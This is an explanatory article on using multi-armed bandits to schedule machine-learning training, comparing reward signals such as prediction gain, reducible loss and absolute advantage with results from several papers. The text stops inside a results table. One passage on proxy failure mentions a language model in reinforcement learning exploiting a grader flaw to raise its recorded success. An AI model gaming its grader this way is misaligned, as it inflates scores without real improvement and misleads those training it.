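# Multi-armed bandits for scheduling machine-learning training, and how the schedules go wrong

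## How a bandit schedules training

A multi-armed bandit is a method that repeatedly chooses one of several options and measures the reward only for that option. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler finds out what a machine pays only by playing it. Machine-learning researchers use bandits during training to decide what a model trains on next. The options, or arms, are then datasets, tasks, difficulty levels or training objectives. The bandit is the scheduler, the model is the learner, and the reward is a number produced during training, called the signal.

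The usual alternative is a static mixture. The trainer sets the proportions of the data before the run, say 60 percent web text and 10 percent code, and doesn't change them. A bandit scheduler is worth using only if it produces a better model than a good static mixture, or an equally good one sooner.

### What training involves

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. In supervised training, the learner predicts something that the data already contain, such as the next word of a text, and the loss measures how bad the prediction was. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the right answer, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. The gradient of the loss gives how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter increases. A gradient update moves all the parameters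 a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Trainers compute each update on a group of examples, called a batch, because the direction from a single example is too erratic.

In reinforcement learning, the learner makes a complete attempt at a problem, called a rollout, and a grader scores it, rather than giving the learner a right answer to copy. For a language model, the problem may be a math problem and the grader a program that compares the final answer with the known one. In a common method, the learner attempts the same problem several times, and each rollout receives an advantage, which is its score minus the average score for that problem. Suppose the grader accepts two rollouts out of eight, a success rate p of 0.25, and scores each accepted rollout 1 and each rejected one 0. The two accepted rollouts then have an advantage of 0.75, and the other six have an advantage of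 −0.25. The update makes answers like the accepted ones more probable and answers like the rejected ones less probable. If the grader accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero, and the learner learns nothing from the problem, though the rollouts may have taken as much computing time as any others.

### Why the order and share of tasks can matter

Training on any task updates the same parameters and draws on the same budget. Each batch of code leaves one fewer batch for arithmetic, and an update that lowers the loss on code may raise or lower the loss on arithmetic.

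Problems with rare rewards provide clear evidence that the order of training matters. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to reach a target in Minecraft mazes with walls and lava between the rooms. The agent made no progress when trained only on the hardest maze, which had four rooms, and progressed slowly on an even mix of five mazes. A hand-made sequence that began with a single room brought it to an acceptable level on the hardest maze, and the paper's automatic scheduler did about as well. The experiment was small, with three runs per method, but there is a plausible explanation for the result. An agent that begins by acting at random gets no reward until it happens to reach the target, and the number of attempts this takes grows exponentially with the number of steps to the target. After practising on one room, the agent has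 less of the route left to find by chance.

Supervised training can show the same pattern. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) had a network read a sequence of random bits and write it out a given number of times. Sequence length and number of repeats each ran from 1 to 13, which made 169 tasks. A network that trained only on the hardest task, length 13 with 13 repeats, failed to learn it. In another experiment, on text generated by simple statistical models, training directly on the target task from the start was most efficient, so the easier tasks were unnecessary. They also found an even mixture of tasks surprisingly hard to beat. They guess that this is because the tasks on which the network is improving fastest already dominate the gradients, so an even mixture already provides a rough curriculum.

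Shares matter for a different reason in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) conclude that a mixture fixed in advance is unlikely to stay the best throughout a run. They give the example of code and mathematics, which speed up learning when the data budget is small. As the budget grows, their marginal benefit shrinks, and more varied web text may deserve the larger share.

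To write the schedule by hand, a trainer has to rank the tasks by difficulty, decide when the learner has mastered each one, and keep enough old material in the mix to prevent forgetting, the loss of skill on tasks that the learner no longer practises. Ranking can be a problem because tasks may be hard in several ways or have no natural order. A bandit needs a list of arms and a signal, but no ranking or mastery threshold.

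### The bandit problem and the training loop

In each round of a bandit problem, the scheduler picks one arm and sees only that arm's payoff. It must therefore choose between picking the arm with the best record so far (exploitation), to collect payoff now, and trying other arms (exploration), which gives up some immediate payoff but may turn up a better arm.

In the textbook case, each arm has fixed odds, so exploration can taper off once the odds are clear. In training, the payoffs change over time, which makes the problem non-stationary. The model has less left to learn from a task as it practices, and skill gained on one task can make another learnable. The scheduler therefore has to keep exploring until the end of the run and give recent payoffs more weight than old ones.

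One round of the loop has five steps. The details below are those of Graves and colleagues' version.

1. The scheduler chooses an arm at random, with higher probabilities for arms that have paid well. A fixed 5 percent of the probability goes to an even draw over all arms, so that none drops out for good.
2. The training program draws a batch from that arm. The whole batch comes from one task, since a mixed batch would make the signal noisier.
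3. The learner makes a gradient update on the batch.
4. The program measures the signal, for instance the fall in loss from before the update to after it. It divides the result by the time that the batch took to process, because what counts is progress per unit of time. It then rescales the figure to lie between −1 and 1, since the raw amounts vary a great deal over a run.
5. The scheduler uses the figure to revise the standing of the arm it chose.

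Here is one round with invented numbers and a simpler rule. The three arms are arithmetic, code and translation. For each arm, the scheduler keeps a running estimate of how much the loss falls in a round. Nine times in ten it picks the arm with the highest estimate, and otherwise it picks one of the three at random.

| Arm | Estimate before | Chance of selection | Signal received | Estimate after |
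|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.10 | 3.3% | none | 0.10 |
| Code | 0.30 | 93.3% | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 3.3% | none | 0.20 |

The scheduler picks code. The learner trains on a batch of code, and its loss on fresh code examples drops from 2.40 to 2.34, so the signal is 0.06. The scheduler averages this signal with the old estimate for code, which gives 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.18. Translation now has the highest estimate, so the scheduler will most likely pick it next. The estimate for arithmetic has not changed and may be out of date, since training on code could have made arithmetic easier to learn. In each round, the chance that the scheduler picks arithmetic and updates that estimate is about one in thirty.

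The simplest scheduler that Matiisen and colleagues tested keeps the same kind of running average, here of the change in the learner's score. Nearly all their schedulers worked better when they used the size of the change and ignored its direction. A task whose score is falling then gets more practice, which counters forgetting.

### The signal and the target

The bandit loop doesn't specify the trainer's goal, which is usually for the final model to perform well on tasks held out of training. The trainer can measure that performance only when training is over. Chen, Miao and colleagues write the problem for a static mixture as one optimisation nested inside another. Let k be a list of sampling proportions and θ(k) the parameters that result from training on them. The trainer seeks the k that minimises L(θ(k)), the final model's loss on held-out data. Each evaluation of L requires a complete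 training run, which rules out searching over k directly when the model is large. Letting the proportions vary during the run adds even more candidates. The scheduler's reward is therefore a proxy, a quantity that can be measured during training and should correlate with held-out performance.

An obvious proxy is the learner's current performance on the target task, measured after every update. Graves and colleagues tried this and found that the measurement is noisy. They also found that early in training the learner cannot yet improve on a hard target whatever it practises, so the measurement gives the scheduler little guidance when it is most needed. Matiisen and colleagues had the second problem too, and instead tried to maximise the sum of scores over all tasks, assuming that the final task contains the elements of the easier ones. If that assumption is false, a scheduler can maximise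 its reward without improving performance on the target.

The choice of proxy makes a large difference. On the copying tasks, Graves and colleagues tested different signals with the same bandit algorithm. One signal led to a solution of the hardest task about twice as fast as even sampling, but three others did much worse than even sampling. The comparison is rough because the networks were not all trained in the same way. In *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) find that most bandit methods for pretraining still rely on short-term or proxy rewards such as the loss. They consider the link between these rewards and long-term generalisation an open problem.

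A proxy can fail in three ways. First, it can measure the wrong thing from the start. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) discusses robots rewarded for seeking out large prediction errors, which their designers hoped would produce something like curiosity. Such a robot can get stuck in front of white noise, or keep running into a wall because it cannot predict the bounce. Second, a proxy can be sound at first and become wrong as the learner changes. A dataset that produced high rewards early on may have nothing left to teach, while the scheduler still acts on the dataset's old record. Third, the learner's own behaviour can distort the signal. The same paper describes how a robot rewarded for any drop in its error rate can get the reward by switching from an activity with high errors to one with low errors, without improving at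 either. Similarly, a language model trained with reinforcement learning can come to exploit a flaw in the grader. Its recorded success rate rises, and a scheduler rewarded for rising success rates sends more training to the problems on which the grader is unreliable.

### Origins and present uses

To solve this problem, Oudeyer and colleagues had their robots compare prediction errors only within similar situations. Their system divides the situations a robot can meet into regions and keeps a separate record of errors for each. The reward, called learning progress, is the fall in a region's average error, with the average taken over about 25 recent examples to smooth out chance. Most bandit schedulers for supervised training use a measure derived from it. Pure noise produces no reward over time because the error never falls, and a mastered activity stops producing reward because there is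 no error left to remove. In their experiment with a physical robot on a baby's play mat, the robot first spent its time on what was easy to learn and later moved to harder things, without anyone setting the order. Matiisen and colleagues trace the idea of rewarding progress to earlier work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, from 1991.

In 2012, Lopes and Oudeyer framed the problem as a bandit problem by imagining a "strategic student" who has limited time to divide among several topics and wants the highest average mark. Their algorithm used bandit techniques to estimate, during study, how much progress the student was making in each topic. Graves and colleagues, at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, cite that work as an inspiration. Their 2017 paper and the one by Matiisen and colleagues, some of whom were at OpenAI, independently applied the approach to neural networks. The DeepMind group used only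 supervised tasks, while Matiisen's group also used reinforcement learning. Both worked with small networks and with tasks that a researcher could list and largely understand, which are much easier to work with than a language model's training data.

Bandit schedulers are now used at several stages of language-model training. In pretraining, the arms are usually data domains such as web pages, books and code. One method, Online Data Mixing, computes each domain's reward from the training loss and adjusts the sampling proportions during the run. In instruction tuning, where a model later learns from examples of requests and good responses, the arms are whole datasets. The bandit survey by Chen and colleagues describes DynamixSFT, which adapts the mixture of datasets during the run. In reinforcement learning, the arms can be subjects or difficulty levels. The bandit's reward is then computed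 from rollouts that training already requires, for example as the average absolute value of the advantages.

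## Choosing the signal in supervised training

Every update in supervised training already produces a loss and a gradient. A scheduler can use these as its signal, or the training program can make further measurements. A further measurement usually requires a forward pass, in which the learner makes predictions on a batch and the program computes the loss. Computing the gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as long as the forward pass.

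The table lists the main candidates, ordered roughly from least to most computation. θ and θ′ are the learner's parameters before and after an update on batch x, and L(x, θ) is the loss on x. x′ is a fresh batch that the update did not use.

| Signal | Formula | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | L(x, θ) | None | High on data that no model can predict |
| Squared gradient norm | ‖∇L(x, θ)‖² | Almost none | Rewards noise |
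| Prediction gain | L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′) | One forward pass | Rewards noise, though less |
| Self-prediction gain | L(x′, θ) − L(x′, θ′), x′ from the same task | Two forward passes | Varies a lot by chance |
| Target gain | Same formula, x′ from the target task | Two forward passes | Varies a lot, and is near zero early on |
| Complexity gain | Growth in a measure of the network's complexity | Training with a complexity penalty | Depends on the measure |

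### Raw loss

Raw loss can serve as the signal because a learner with a high loss on some data may have much left to learn from it. Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023) used it for Online Data Mixing, the pretraining method mentioned earlier, in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*. They justify the choice using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity measures how uncertain the learner is about the next token, and they treat that uncertainty as the information it stands to gain. The published algorithm rewards the level of the loss, although Chen and colleagues describe it as rewarding domains whose loss has recently fallen.

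Albalak and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens from the Pile, an open collection of text in 22 domains. Online Data Mixing matched the final perplexity of the Pile's own hand-set proportions in 30 percent fewer steps, and its final perplexity was 4.8 percent lower. Compared with the best competing static mixture, it needed 19 percent fewer steps and its final perplexity was 2.4 percent lower. The scheduler added 0.000007 percent to the training time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy was 28.4 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for the Pile's proportions. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the difference means little.

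It is hard to tell how much of the gain in perplexity came from the signal. The measure was an unweighted average over the 22 domains, so a scheduler could improve it by sampling the domains more evenly than the Pile's proportions do. Online Data Mixing did move closer to even sampling. Its update rule tends that way whatever the signal, because the factor that multiplies the rewards shrinks toward zero over the run. Albalak and colleagues did not include uniform sampling, the obvious control.

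A more basic problem with raw loss is that part of it comes from randomness that no model could predict, and training cannot push the loss below this floor. Suppose that chat logs have a current loss of 3.05 and a floor of 3.00, while code has a current loss of 1.80 and a floor of 1.00. A scheduler that uses raw loss picks the chat logs, even though training can remove only 0.05 from their loss, against 0.80 for code. A scheduler that uses the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor, picks code. Something like this may have happened in the Pile experiment, where GitHub was among the three domains whose share fell most and the four on which Online Data Mixing ended with the worst perplexity of the methods compared.

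High loss does not reliably indicate useful data either. In a pilot study for *DynamixSFT* (2025), Shin, Ji and colleagues split instruction-tuning data into thirds by a larger model's loss on it, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each third. Training on the high-loss third gave better scores than the low-loss third on knowledge and reasoning (29.6 against 28.5), but worse scores on code and math (20.0 against 22.3). Averaged over ten benchmarks, the low-loss third gave slightly better scores.

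### Subtracting a reference loss

The trainer doesn't know the floor, but can estimate it with a second model. DoReMi, a method for finding static mixtures, does this with a small reference model. It then trains a small proxy model whose domain weights change during the run. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models*, the weights shift toward the domains with the largest excess loss, which is the proxy model's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same domain. The average of the weights over the run becomes the static mixture used to train the large model. A bandit could use the same signal, though DoReMi itself is not a bandit because it measures all the domains.

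In the example above, suppose the reference model reaches a loss of 3.02 on chat logs and 1.20 on code. The excess losses are 0.03 and 0.60, so code rightly gets more weight. If the reference model had instead learned little about code and stopped at 1.79, the excess loss for code would be only 0.01. The chat logs would get more weight again, and the mistake couldn't be detected from the excess losses alone. A version of DoReMi that runs during the main training also sets negative excess losses to zero, so a domain on which the learner already has a lower loss than the reference model gives no signal, however much the learner could still improve on it.

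Reducible holdout loss applies the same subtraction to single examples, using a reference model trained on separate, held-out data. A mislabelled example has a high loss under both models, so most of it cancels. An example the learner has already learned well has a low loss under both. The difference remains large for examples that other data of the same kind would help to predict. If the held-out set is small or unlike the training data, the reference model is poor and the losses do not cancel properly.

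References can also become unsuitable when the setup changes. Albalak and colleagues first trained their model, which had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, using DoReMi's published proportions, which came from models with a vocabulary of 256,000. Test perplexity was 0.7 percent worse than with the Pile's proportions. With proportions recomputed for the smaller vocabulary, it was 2.6 percent better than with the Pile's.

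Two later methods avoid training a reference model. Sheared LLaMA predicts each domain's final loss from a scaling law, a formula fitted to how loss falls as models and datasets grow, and subtracts that prediction from the current loss. Velocitune also divides the result by the total fall expected since the start of the run, which gives the share of the improvement still to come. Dividing can change how the domains rank. If chat logs started at 3.25 and code at 5.00, and the predictions equal the floors, both have 20 percent of their improvement left, even though code's loss has sixteen times as far to fall. Both methods depend on the scaling law, so errors in its predictions make the signal less accurate.

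### Why prediction gain rewards noise

Another way to ignore the floor is to measure how much the loss falls, since a constant cancels out of the difference. Prediction gain measures this fall on the batch the learner has just trained on, but the loss on that batch falls even when there is nothing to learn.

A learner that predicts flips of a fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.50. After seeing one head, it raises the probability to 0.51. Its loss on that flip falls from 0.693 to 0.673, a prediction gain of 0.020, but its average loss on new flips rises very slightly. A tail would have moved the probability the other way and also produced a gain, so a scheduler rewarded for prediction gain can keep earning reward from these flips indefinitely.

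Graves and colleagues derive the size of the effect. Let g be the gradient on the sampled batch, ḡ the average gradient over all batches from the task, and α the learning rate. In the simplest form of training, the update changes the parameters by −αg. When this step is small, the loss on any batch falls by about α times the dot product of that batch's gradient with g.

- On the training batch itself, the fall is α‖g‖². This is the prediction gain.
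- The average loss over the task has gradient ḡ, so it falls by αḡ·g, which on average is α‖ḡ‖². This is the true progress.
- The average of ‖g‖² equals ‖ḡ‖² plus the gradient variance V, the mean squared distance of g from ḡ.

Putting these together gives:

**expected prediction gain = α‖ḡ‖² + αV = true progress + α × gradient variance**

The last line of the published derivation omits the factor α before the variance, though the lines above it imply it. If two tasks have equal true progress, a scheduler that uses prediction gain will favour the one whose examples would move the parameters in more varied directions.

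In one dimension, with α set to 1, the bias can reverse the ranking of two tasks. The numbers here are invented.

| Task | Mean gradient | Variance | True progress | Prediction gain, one example | Prediction gain, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable task | 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9.03 |
| Pure noise | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0.50 |
| Learnable task, late in training | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.28 |

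With one example at a time, noise scores 16 and the learnable task 10. Averaging the gradient over 32 independent examples divides the variance by 32 without changing the mean, so the learnable task scores higher. Here even a batch of two would be enough. But the true progress shrinks as the learner masters the task, while the noise stays the same. In the last row, noise again scores higher at a batch size of 32, and preventing this would take more than 60 examples per batch. A scheduler can therefore work well for most of a run and then shift toward noisy data near the end.

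The squared gradient norm has the same bias. It is also an accurate proxy for the fall in loss only when the loss changes linearly along the step, whereas prediction gain measures the actual fall, including the effect of curvature.

### Fresh batches and complexity

Self-prediction gain removes the bias by measuring the fall in loss on a second batch from the same task. If the second batch has gradient g′, the fall is about αg′·g. The batches are independent, so their sampling errors are uncorrelated and the average is α‖ḡ‖², the true progress. Graves and colleagues expect this signal to vary more from round to round because it depends on two samples. It can be negative even for a task that the learner is mastering.

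If the second batch comes from the target task, the same calculation gives α times the product of the two tasks' gradients. This target gain is positive when an update on the chosen task moves the parameters in a direction that also helps the target. DoGE, another method for finding static mixtures, uses such products as its signal. If several tasks matter equally, the second batch can come from a randomly chosen task, which adds another source of randomness.

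Complexity gain is based on the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that needs the fewest bits to describe itself and the data together. A network that follows this principle should become more complex only when this saves more bits in describing the data than it adds to describing the network. Random data can't be compressed, so training on them should add little complexity. Graves and colleagues trained networks with variational inference, which learns a mean and a variance for every parameter. The complexity is the distance of these distributions from a simple starting distribution, and the signal is the growth in that distance after an update. They tried both the measured growth and an estimate of it from gradients. For ordinary networks they used the growth in the sum of squared parameters, with a penalty on that sum during training. Without the penalty the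 signal was unreliable, presumably because nothing pushed the network to become simpler when the data were uninformative.

### Which signals worked

Graves and colleagues compared the signals on three groups of tasks, with ten random starting points for each configuration. The first group tested whether the scheduler could tell structure from noise. They fitted eleven simple statistical models to the King James Bible, each predicting a character from a different number of preceding characters, from zero to ten, and generated text from each model. Text from models with longer memory has more structure and a lower achievable loss. With most of the complexity signals, the scheduler moved quickly to the text with the most structure, but with the loss-based signals it began with simpler, noisier text and moved more slowly. The variance bias can't be the only cause of this early preference for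 noisier text, because it also appeared with self-prediction gain.

On the 169 copying tasks, prediction gain, self-prediction gain and target gain all solved the hardest task somewhat faster than uniform sampling. Among networks that used variational inference, the gradient estimate of complexity growth took about half as long as uniform sampling. Its schedule concentrated first on short sequences with many repeats, then on long sequences with few. The loss fell even on many tasks that the scheduler rarely chose. Growth in squared parameters did much worse than uniform sampling, though it had picked sensible text in the first experiment, and so did the squared gradient norm.

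The third group was bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks. With prediction gain, the learner clearly learned faster and completed more tasks than with uniform sampling, where completing a task meant answering at least 95 percent of its questions correctly. Training concentrated on path finding, one of the harder tasks, until the learner had solved it. Self-prediction gain helped less. The gradient estimate of complexity growth was ahead of uniform sampling at first and slightly behind later, and the other signals matched uniform sampling or did worse.

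Graves and colleagues conclude that prediction gain was the most consistent signal for ordinary training, despite its bias. The derivation suggests that the bias did little harm because their batches of 32 examples, or 16 for bAbI, shrank the variance term. The copying and question-answering tasks also have exact answers, so none of them was pure noise. The result is good evidence for prediction gain on clean data with reasonable batch sizes, but much weaker evidence for using it on web text, where some sources are close to unpredictable.

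### Translation and speech

In *Bandits Don't Follow Rules*, Kreutzer, Vilar and Sokolov (2021) tested the signals on more realistic data. They trained translation models with a bandit that chose between two kinds of text, five subject domains, or up to 99 languages paired with English. They compared raw loss, prediction gain, and prediction gain as a fraction of the loss, computing each on either the training batch or a small development set with equal shares of every domain or language. Prediction gain on the development set is target gain extended to several equally important tasks.

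For the five domains, they measured quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Ordinary training on shuffled data scored 39.4. With signals from the training batch, raw loss scored 39.1, prediction gain 40.3 and relative gain 38.8. With signals from the development set, raw loss scored 40.0 and both gains scored 40.6. Kreutzer and colleagues explain the improvement from using the development set by saying that a high training loss may mean the examples are noisy, new or merely unusual.

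Small differences between the signals may not mean much. By the published formula, the development-set version of raw loss is measured before the update, on a batch unrelated to the arm that the scheduler chose, so it contains no information about that arm. Yet it beat ordinary training in this test. In the test with two kinds of text it scored 27.5, between prediction gain on the development set (27.4) and on the training batch (27.7). Some of the improvement over ordinary training probably came from something other than the signal, such as drawing each batch from a single source.

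The comparison with static sampling, shown in the table as average BLEU scores, supports this. The static rules were uniform sampling, sampling in proportion to size, and compromises between the two.

| Data | Ordinary training | Best static rule | Best bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five domains | 39.4 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Eight diverse languages into English | 25.4 | 26.9 | 26.3 |
| Eight related languages into English | 22.9 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
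| Many languages into English | 28.4 | 30.2 | 29.5 |
| English into many languages | 19.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 |

The best static rule matched or beat the bandit on all the multilingual data, but a trainer would have had to know which rule to use. Sampling in proportion to size did best on the two sets of eight languages but did worse than ordinary training on the larger collection. For the five domains, the bandit with prediction gain on the development set improved every domain over ordinary training, which no static rule did. In the test with two kinds of text, however, filtering out the noisiest 30 percent of the sentences raised the score by 1.3 points without any scheduler, while no bandit on the unfiltered data gained more than 1.2.

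*A Bandit Approach to Curriculum Generation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kuznetsova, Kumar and Tyers, 2021) compares prediction gain with self-prediction gain on 27 hours of Tatar speech. It sorts the recordings into five arms by how well the files compress, since noisy audio compresses badly. With one bandit algorithm, the scheduler chose noisy recordings first when using prediction gain and clean ones first when using self-prediction gain. The paper suggests that hard examples contain more information, but the variance bias would also put noisy recordings first. With a second algorithm, neither order appeared.

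The effect on accuracy was small. In the most successful configurations, self-prediction gain lowered the share of wrong words from 86.5 to 85.2 percent with the first algorithm and raised it from 85.8 to 85.9 percent with the second. The version of self-prediction gain used here takes the loss on one batch before the update and subtracts the loss on a new batch after it. On average this equals the true progress, but any difference in difficulty between the two batches also affects the signal.

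### Looking one step ahead

In ordinary bandit training, the scheduler gets information about an arm only when the model trains on it. In DynamixSFT, the instruction-tuning method of Shin and colleagues, the program tests every dataset once every 50 steps. It takes a batch from each, makes a temporary update, records the relative prediction gain (the fall in loss as a fraction of the loss before the update), and restores the old parameters. The scheduler keeps a running average of these gains. This is not strictly a bandit problem, because the scheduler receives a payoff for every arm. If the program measures the gain on the batch that produced the update, as the description implies, the signal has the variance bias too.

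Compared with sampling datasets in proportion to their size, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average over ten benchmarks from 50.0 to 52.6 on a collection of 16 datasets and from 61.6 to 63.1 on a collection of 19. The scheduler also multiplies its preferences by the datasets' original proportions, which keeps the mixture near its starting point. Without this anchor, a 1-billion-parameter model's average fell from 27.7 to 25.9, below the 26.7 that proportional sampling scored on the same data. The look-ahead signal was useful for adjusting a sensible mixture but wasn't good enough to find one without the anchor.

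The size of the signal depends on the learning rate. For a small step, the loss falls by about α‖g‖², where α is the learning rate and g is the gradient, so halving the learning rate halves the signal even if the learner has just as much left to learn. Shin and colleagues use this to explain why their mixture changed most in the first half of training, before the learning rate had fallen far. The explanation is incomplete, because they also describe rescaling the payoffs across datasets at each measurement, which would cancel a factor common to all of them. A true bandit measures its arms at different times, so if it last tried an arm when the learning rate was high, that arm's recorded signal can be too high. Dividing each signal by the learning rate at the time of measurement removes most of this effect.

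Shin and colleagues also argue that choosing the largest immediate fall in loss at each step maximises the total fall over the run, because the falls add up to the loss at the start minus the loss at the end. That holds if every payoff measures the same loss, but here each payoff measures the loss on its own dataset. Suppose that an update on dataset A lowers A's loss by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.1, and that an update on B does the reverse. After one update on each, the scheduler has collected a total payoff of 0.2, but both losses are back at their starting values.

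The reported increase in computation is 12.7 percent, which covers one forward pass on each of 19 datasets every 50 steps. The method as described also needs a backward pass for each temporary update and a second forward pass to measure its effect, so the increase should be closer to 50 percent.

### Newer signals for pretraining

Several successors to Online Data Mixing use an estimate of progress as the signal instead of the level of the loss. Most are not strictly bandits, but a bandit could use their signals. Chen and colleagues describe ADO, which fits a scaling curve to each domain's loss during the run. Its signal is the slope of that curve, which estimates how much one more sample would reduce the loss. Chat logs whose loss is already near its minimum have a nearly flat curve and get little weight. Fitting a curve also smooths out much of the noise in single batches. PiKE gives a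 domain more weight when its gradient is large and less when its gradient varies a lot, which directly counteracts the variance term in prediction gain.

GRAPE also measures how fast each domain's loss falls, but instead of rewarding learning progress, it gives more weight to the slowest domains so that none lags behind. Under this rule alone, a domain whose loss can fall no further would count as the slowest and get more training. Velocitune also favours lagging domains, but it estimates the final loss, so it can detect when a domain has reached it.

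Other recent methods again base the signal on the target. TiKMiX estimates how much increasing each domain's share would improve performance on validation data. AC-ODM rewards domains whose gradients align, and Data Mixing Agent uses scores on downstream tests. AC-ODM and Data Mixing Agent both use a small proxy model to help train a separate controller, and Chen and colleagues warn that such a controller may work less well when the main model differs from the proxy.

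These signals have not been ranked on a common test, because the papers use different models, scales and amounts of data. Liu and colleagues report that most data-mixing methods find domain weights that are only slightly better than uniform sampling, and sometimes worse.

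## Choosing the signal in reinforcement learning

In supervised training, a falling loss means that the learner is improving. This isn't true in reinforcement learning, where trainers compute the loss from advantages, which average zero on every problem whether the learner is good or bad at it. A scheduler therefore has to use the grader's scores. Training needs those scores anyway, so most of the signals in the table take almost no extra computation. Here p is the success rate and A is a rollout's advantage.

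| Signal | Formula | Average value if the grader accepts half of all rollouts at random | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the success rate | Change in p per training step | 0 | None |
| Learnability | p(1 − p) | 0.25, the maximum | None |
| Absolute advantage | Average size of A, ignoring its sign | 1.0, the maximum | None |
| Policy improvement | Average of A × (rollout's probability after the update ÷ probability before) | 0 on fresh rollouts, above 0 on the rollouts behind the update | One forward pass per rollout |

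### The slope of the success rate

Matiisen and colleagues rewarded their scheduler with the slope of the learner's score over time. When the grader only accepts or rejects, the slope is the rise in success rate per step. It is zero for tasks the learner has mastered and for tasks it cannot yet do at all. It also averages zero when the grader accepts at random.

The drawback is noise. Suppose the success rate on an arm rises from 0.40 to 0.60 over 100 steps, or 0.002 per step, and the program measures it on 64 rollouts at each step. Each measurement has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of √(p(1 − p)/64), or about 0.06, which is thirty times the progress per step. Fitting a straight line through 16 consecutive measurements reduces the error in the slope to about 0.003 per step, still more than the true slope. Fitting one through 64 measurements reduces it to 0.0004, but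 by then most of the rise is over.

Most of Matiisen and colleagues' schedulers worked better when they ignored the direction of the change, which helped against forgetting. When success rates are noisy, however, ignoring the direction removes the protection against random graders, because chance rises and falls no longer cancel. If the true success rate is constant at p and each measurement uses n rollouts, two measurements differ by about 2√(p(1 − p)/(πn)) on average. With 64 rollouts and a success rate near 0.5, that is 0.07. The scheduler could not distinguish the improving arm in the example from an arm with a coin-flip grader, because both would get about 0.07.

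### Learnability and absolute advantage

Learnability, p(1 − p), can be calculated without comparing scores over time. It is the variance of a score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and half the chance that two rollouts on the same problem get different scores. The learner learns nothing from a group of rollouts with equal scores, so it makes sense to look for problems on which the scores often differ.

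Absolute advantage is closely related. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores for that problem. With scores of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, derive the average size of the result:

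- A share p of the rollouts is accepted, each with an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)).
- A share 1 − p is rejected, each with an advantage of −p/√(p(1 − p)).
- Ignoring the signs, the average is [p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p]/√(p(1 − p)).

This simplifies to:

**average absolute advantage = 2√(p(1 − p))**

The average peaks at 1.0 when p = 0.5, and falls to 0.6 at p = 0.1 or 0.9 and to 0.2 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would be 2p(1 − p), which is twice the learnability.

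Both signals therefore rank single problems in the same order, but they can rank arms differently. Suppose the learner cannot solve half the problems in a geometry arm and solves each of the others half the time, while its success rate is 0.1 on every problem in an algebra arm. Average absolute advantage is higher for algebra (0.6 versus 0.5), but average learnability is higher for geometry (0.125 versus 0.09), so the scheduler would choose algebra using the first signal and geometry using the second.

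With either signal, the program has to compute the value for each problem and then average over the arm. If the learner always solves half of an arm's problems and never solves the other half, the arm's overall success rate is 0.5. Putting 0.5 into the formula gives the maximum value, even though every advantage is zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. In their puzzle experiments, Chen and colleagues gave a correct answer 1 point and a wrong answer in the required format 0.1. If no rollout is correct but half have the right format, the absolute advantage is 1.0, the same as if half were correct. Early in training, a high signal may therefore only mean that the learner is still picking up the format.

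Each rollout contributes to the update its advantage multiplied by the gradient of the log of its probability. Chen and colleagues therefore use the absolute advantage to estimate the size of the update, and they take a large update as a sign that the learner is learning a lot. *DUMP* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same signal and offers a proof that the average size of the contributions is a lower bound on the size of the gradient. It is actually an upper bound, because contributions that point in different directions can cancel, so a large absolute advantage doesn't guarantee a large gradient.

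### Results with absolute advantage

Chen and colleagues' method, Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC), keeps a running average of the absolute advantage for each arm and samples arms with higher averages more often. They tested it on two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Three of the training sets were artificial puzzles: Countdown (combine given numbers to reach a target), Zebra (assign properties to people from clues) and ARC-1D (infer a rule that transforms a string of digits). For each puzzle, the arms were the three easiest levels, and a fourth, harder level was used only for testing. The fourth training set was competition mathematics in five difficulty levels. The table compares SEC with random order, which samples from all the levels throughout training.

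| Test | 3B, random | 3B, SEC | 7B, random | 7B, SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, trained levels | 0.859 | 0.866 | 0.858 | 0.872 |
| Countdown, harder level | 0.479 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.555 |
| Zebra, trained levels | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.587 |
| Zebra, harder level | 0.285 | 0.345 | 0.321 | 0.355 |
| ARC-1D, trained levels | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.514 |
| ARC-1D, harder level | 0.313 | 0.381 | 0.436 | 0.418 |
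| MATH500 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.774 | 0.761 |
| AMC 2022–23 | 0.345 | 0.351 | 0.486 | 0.511 |
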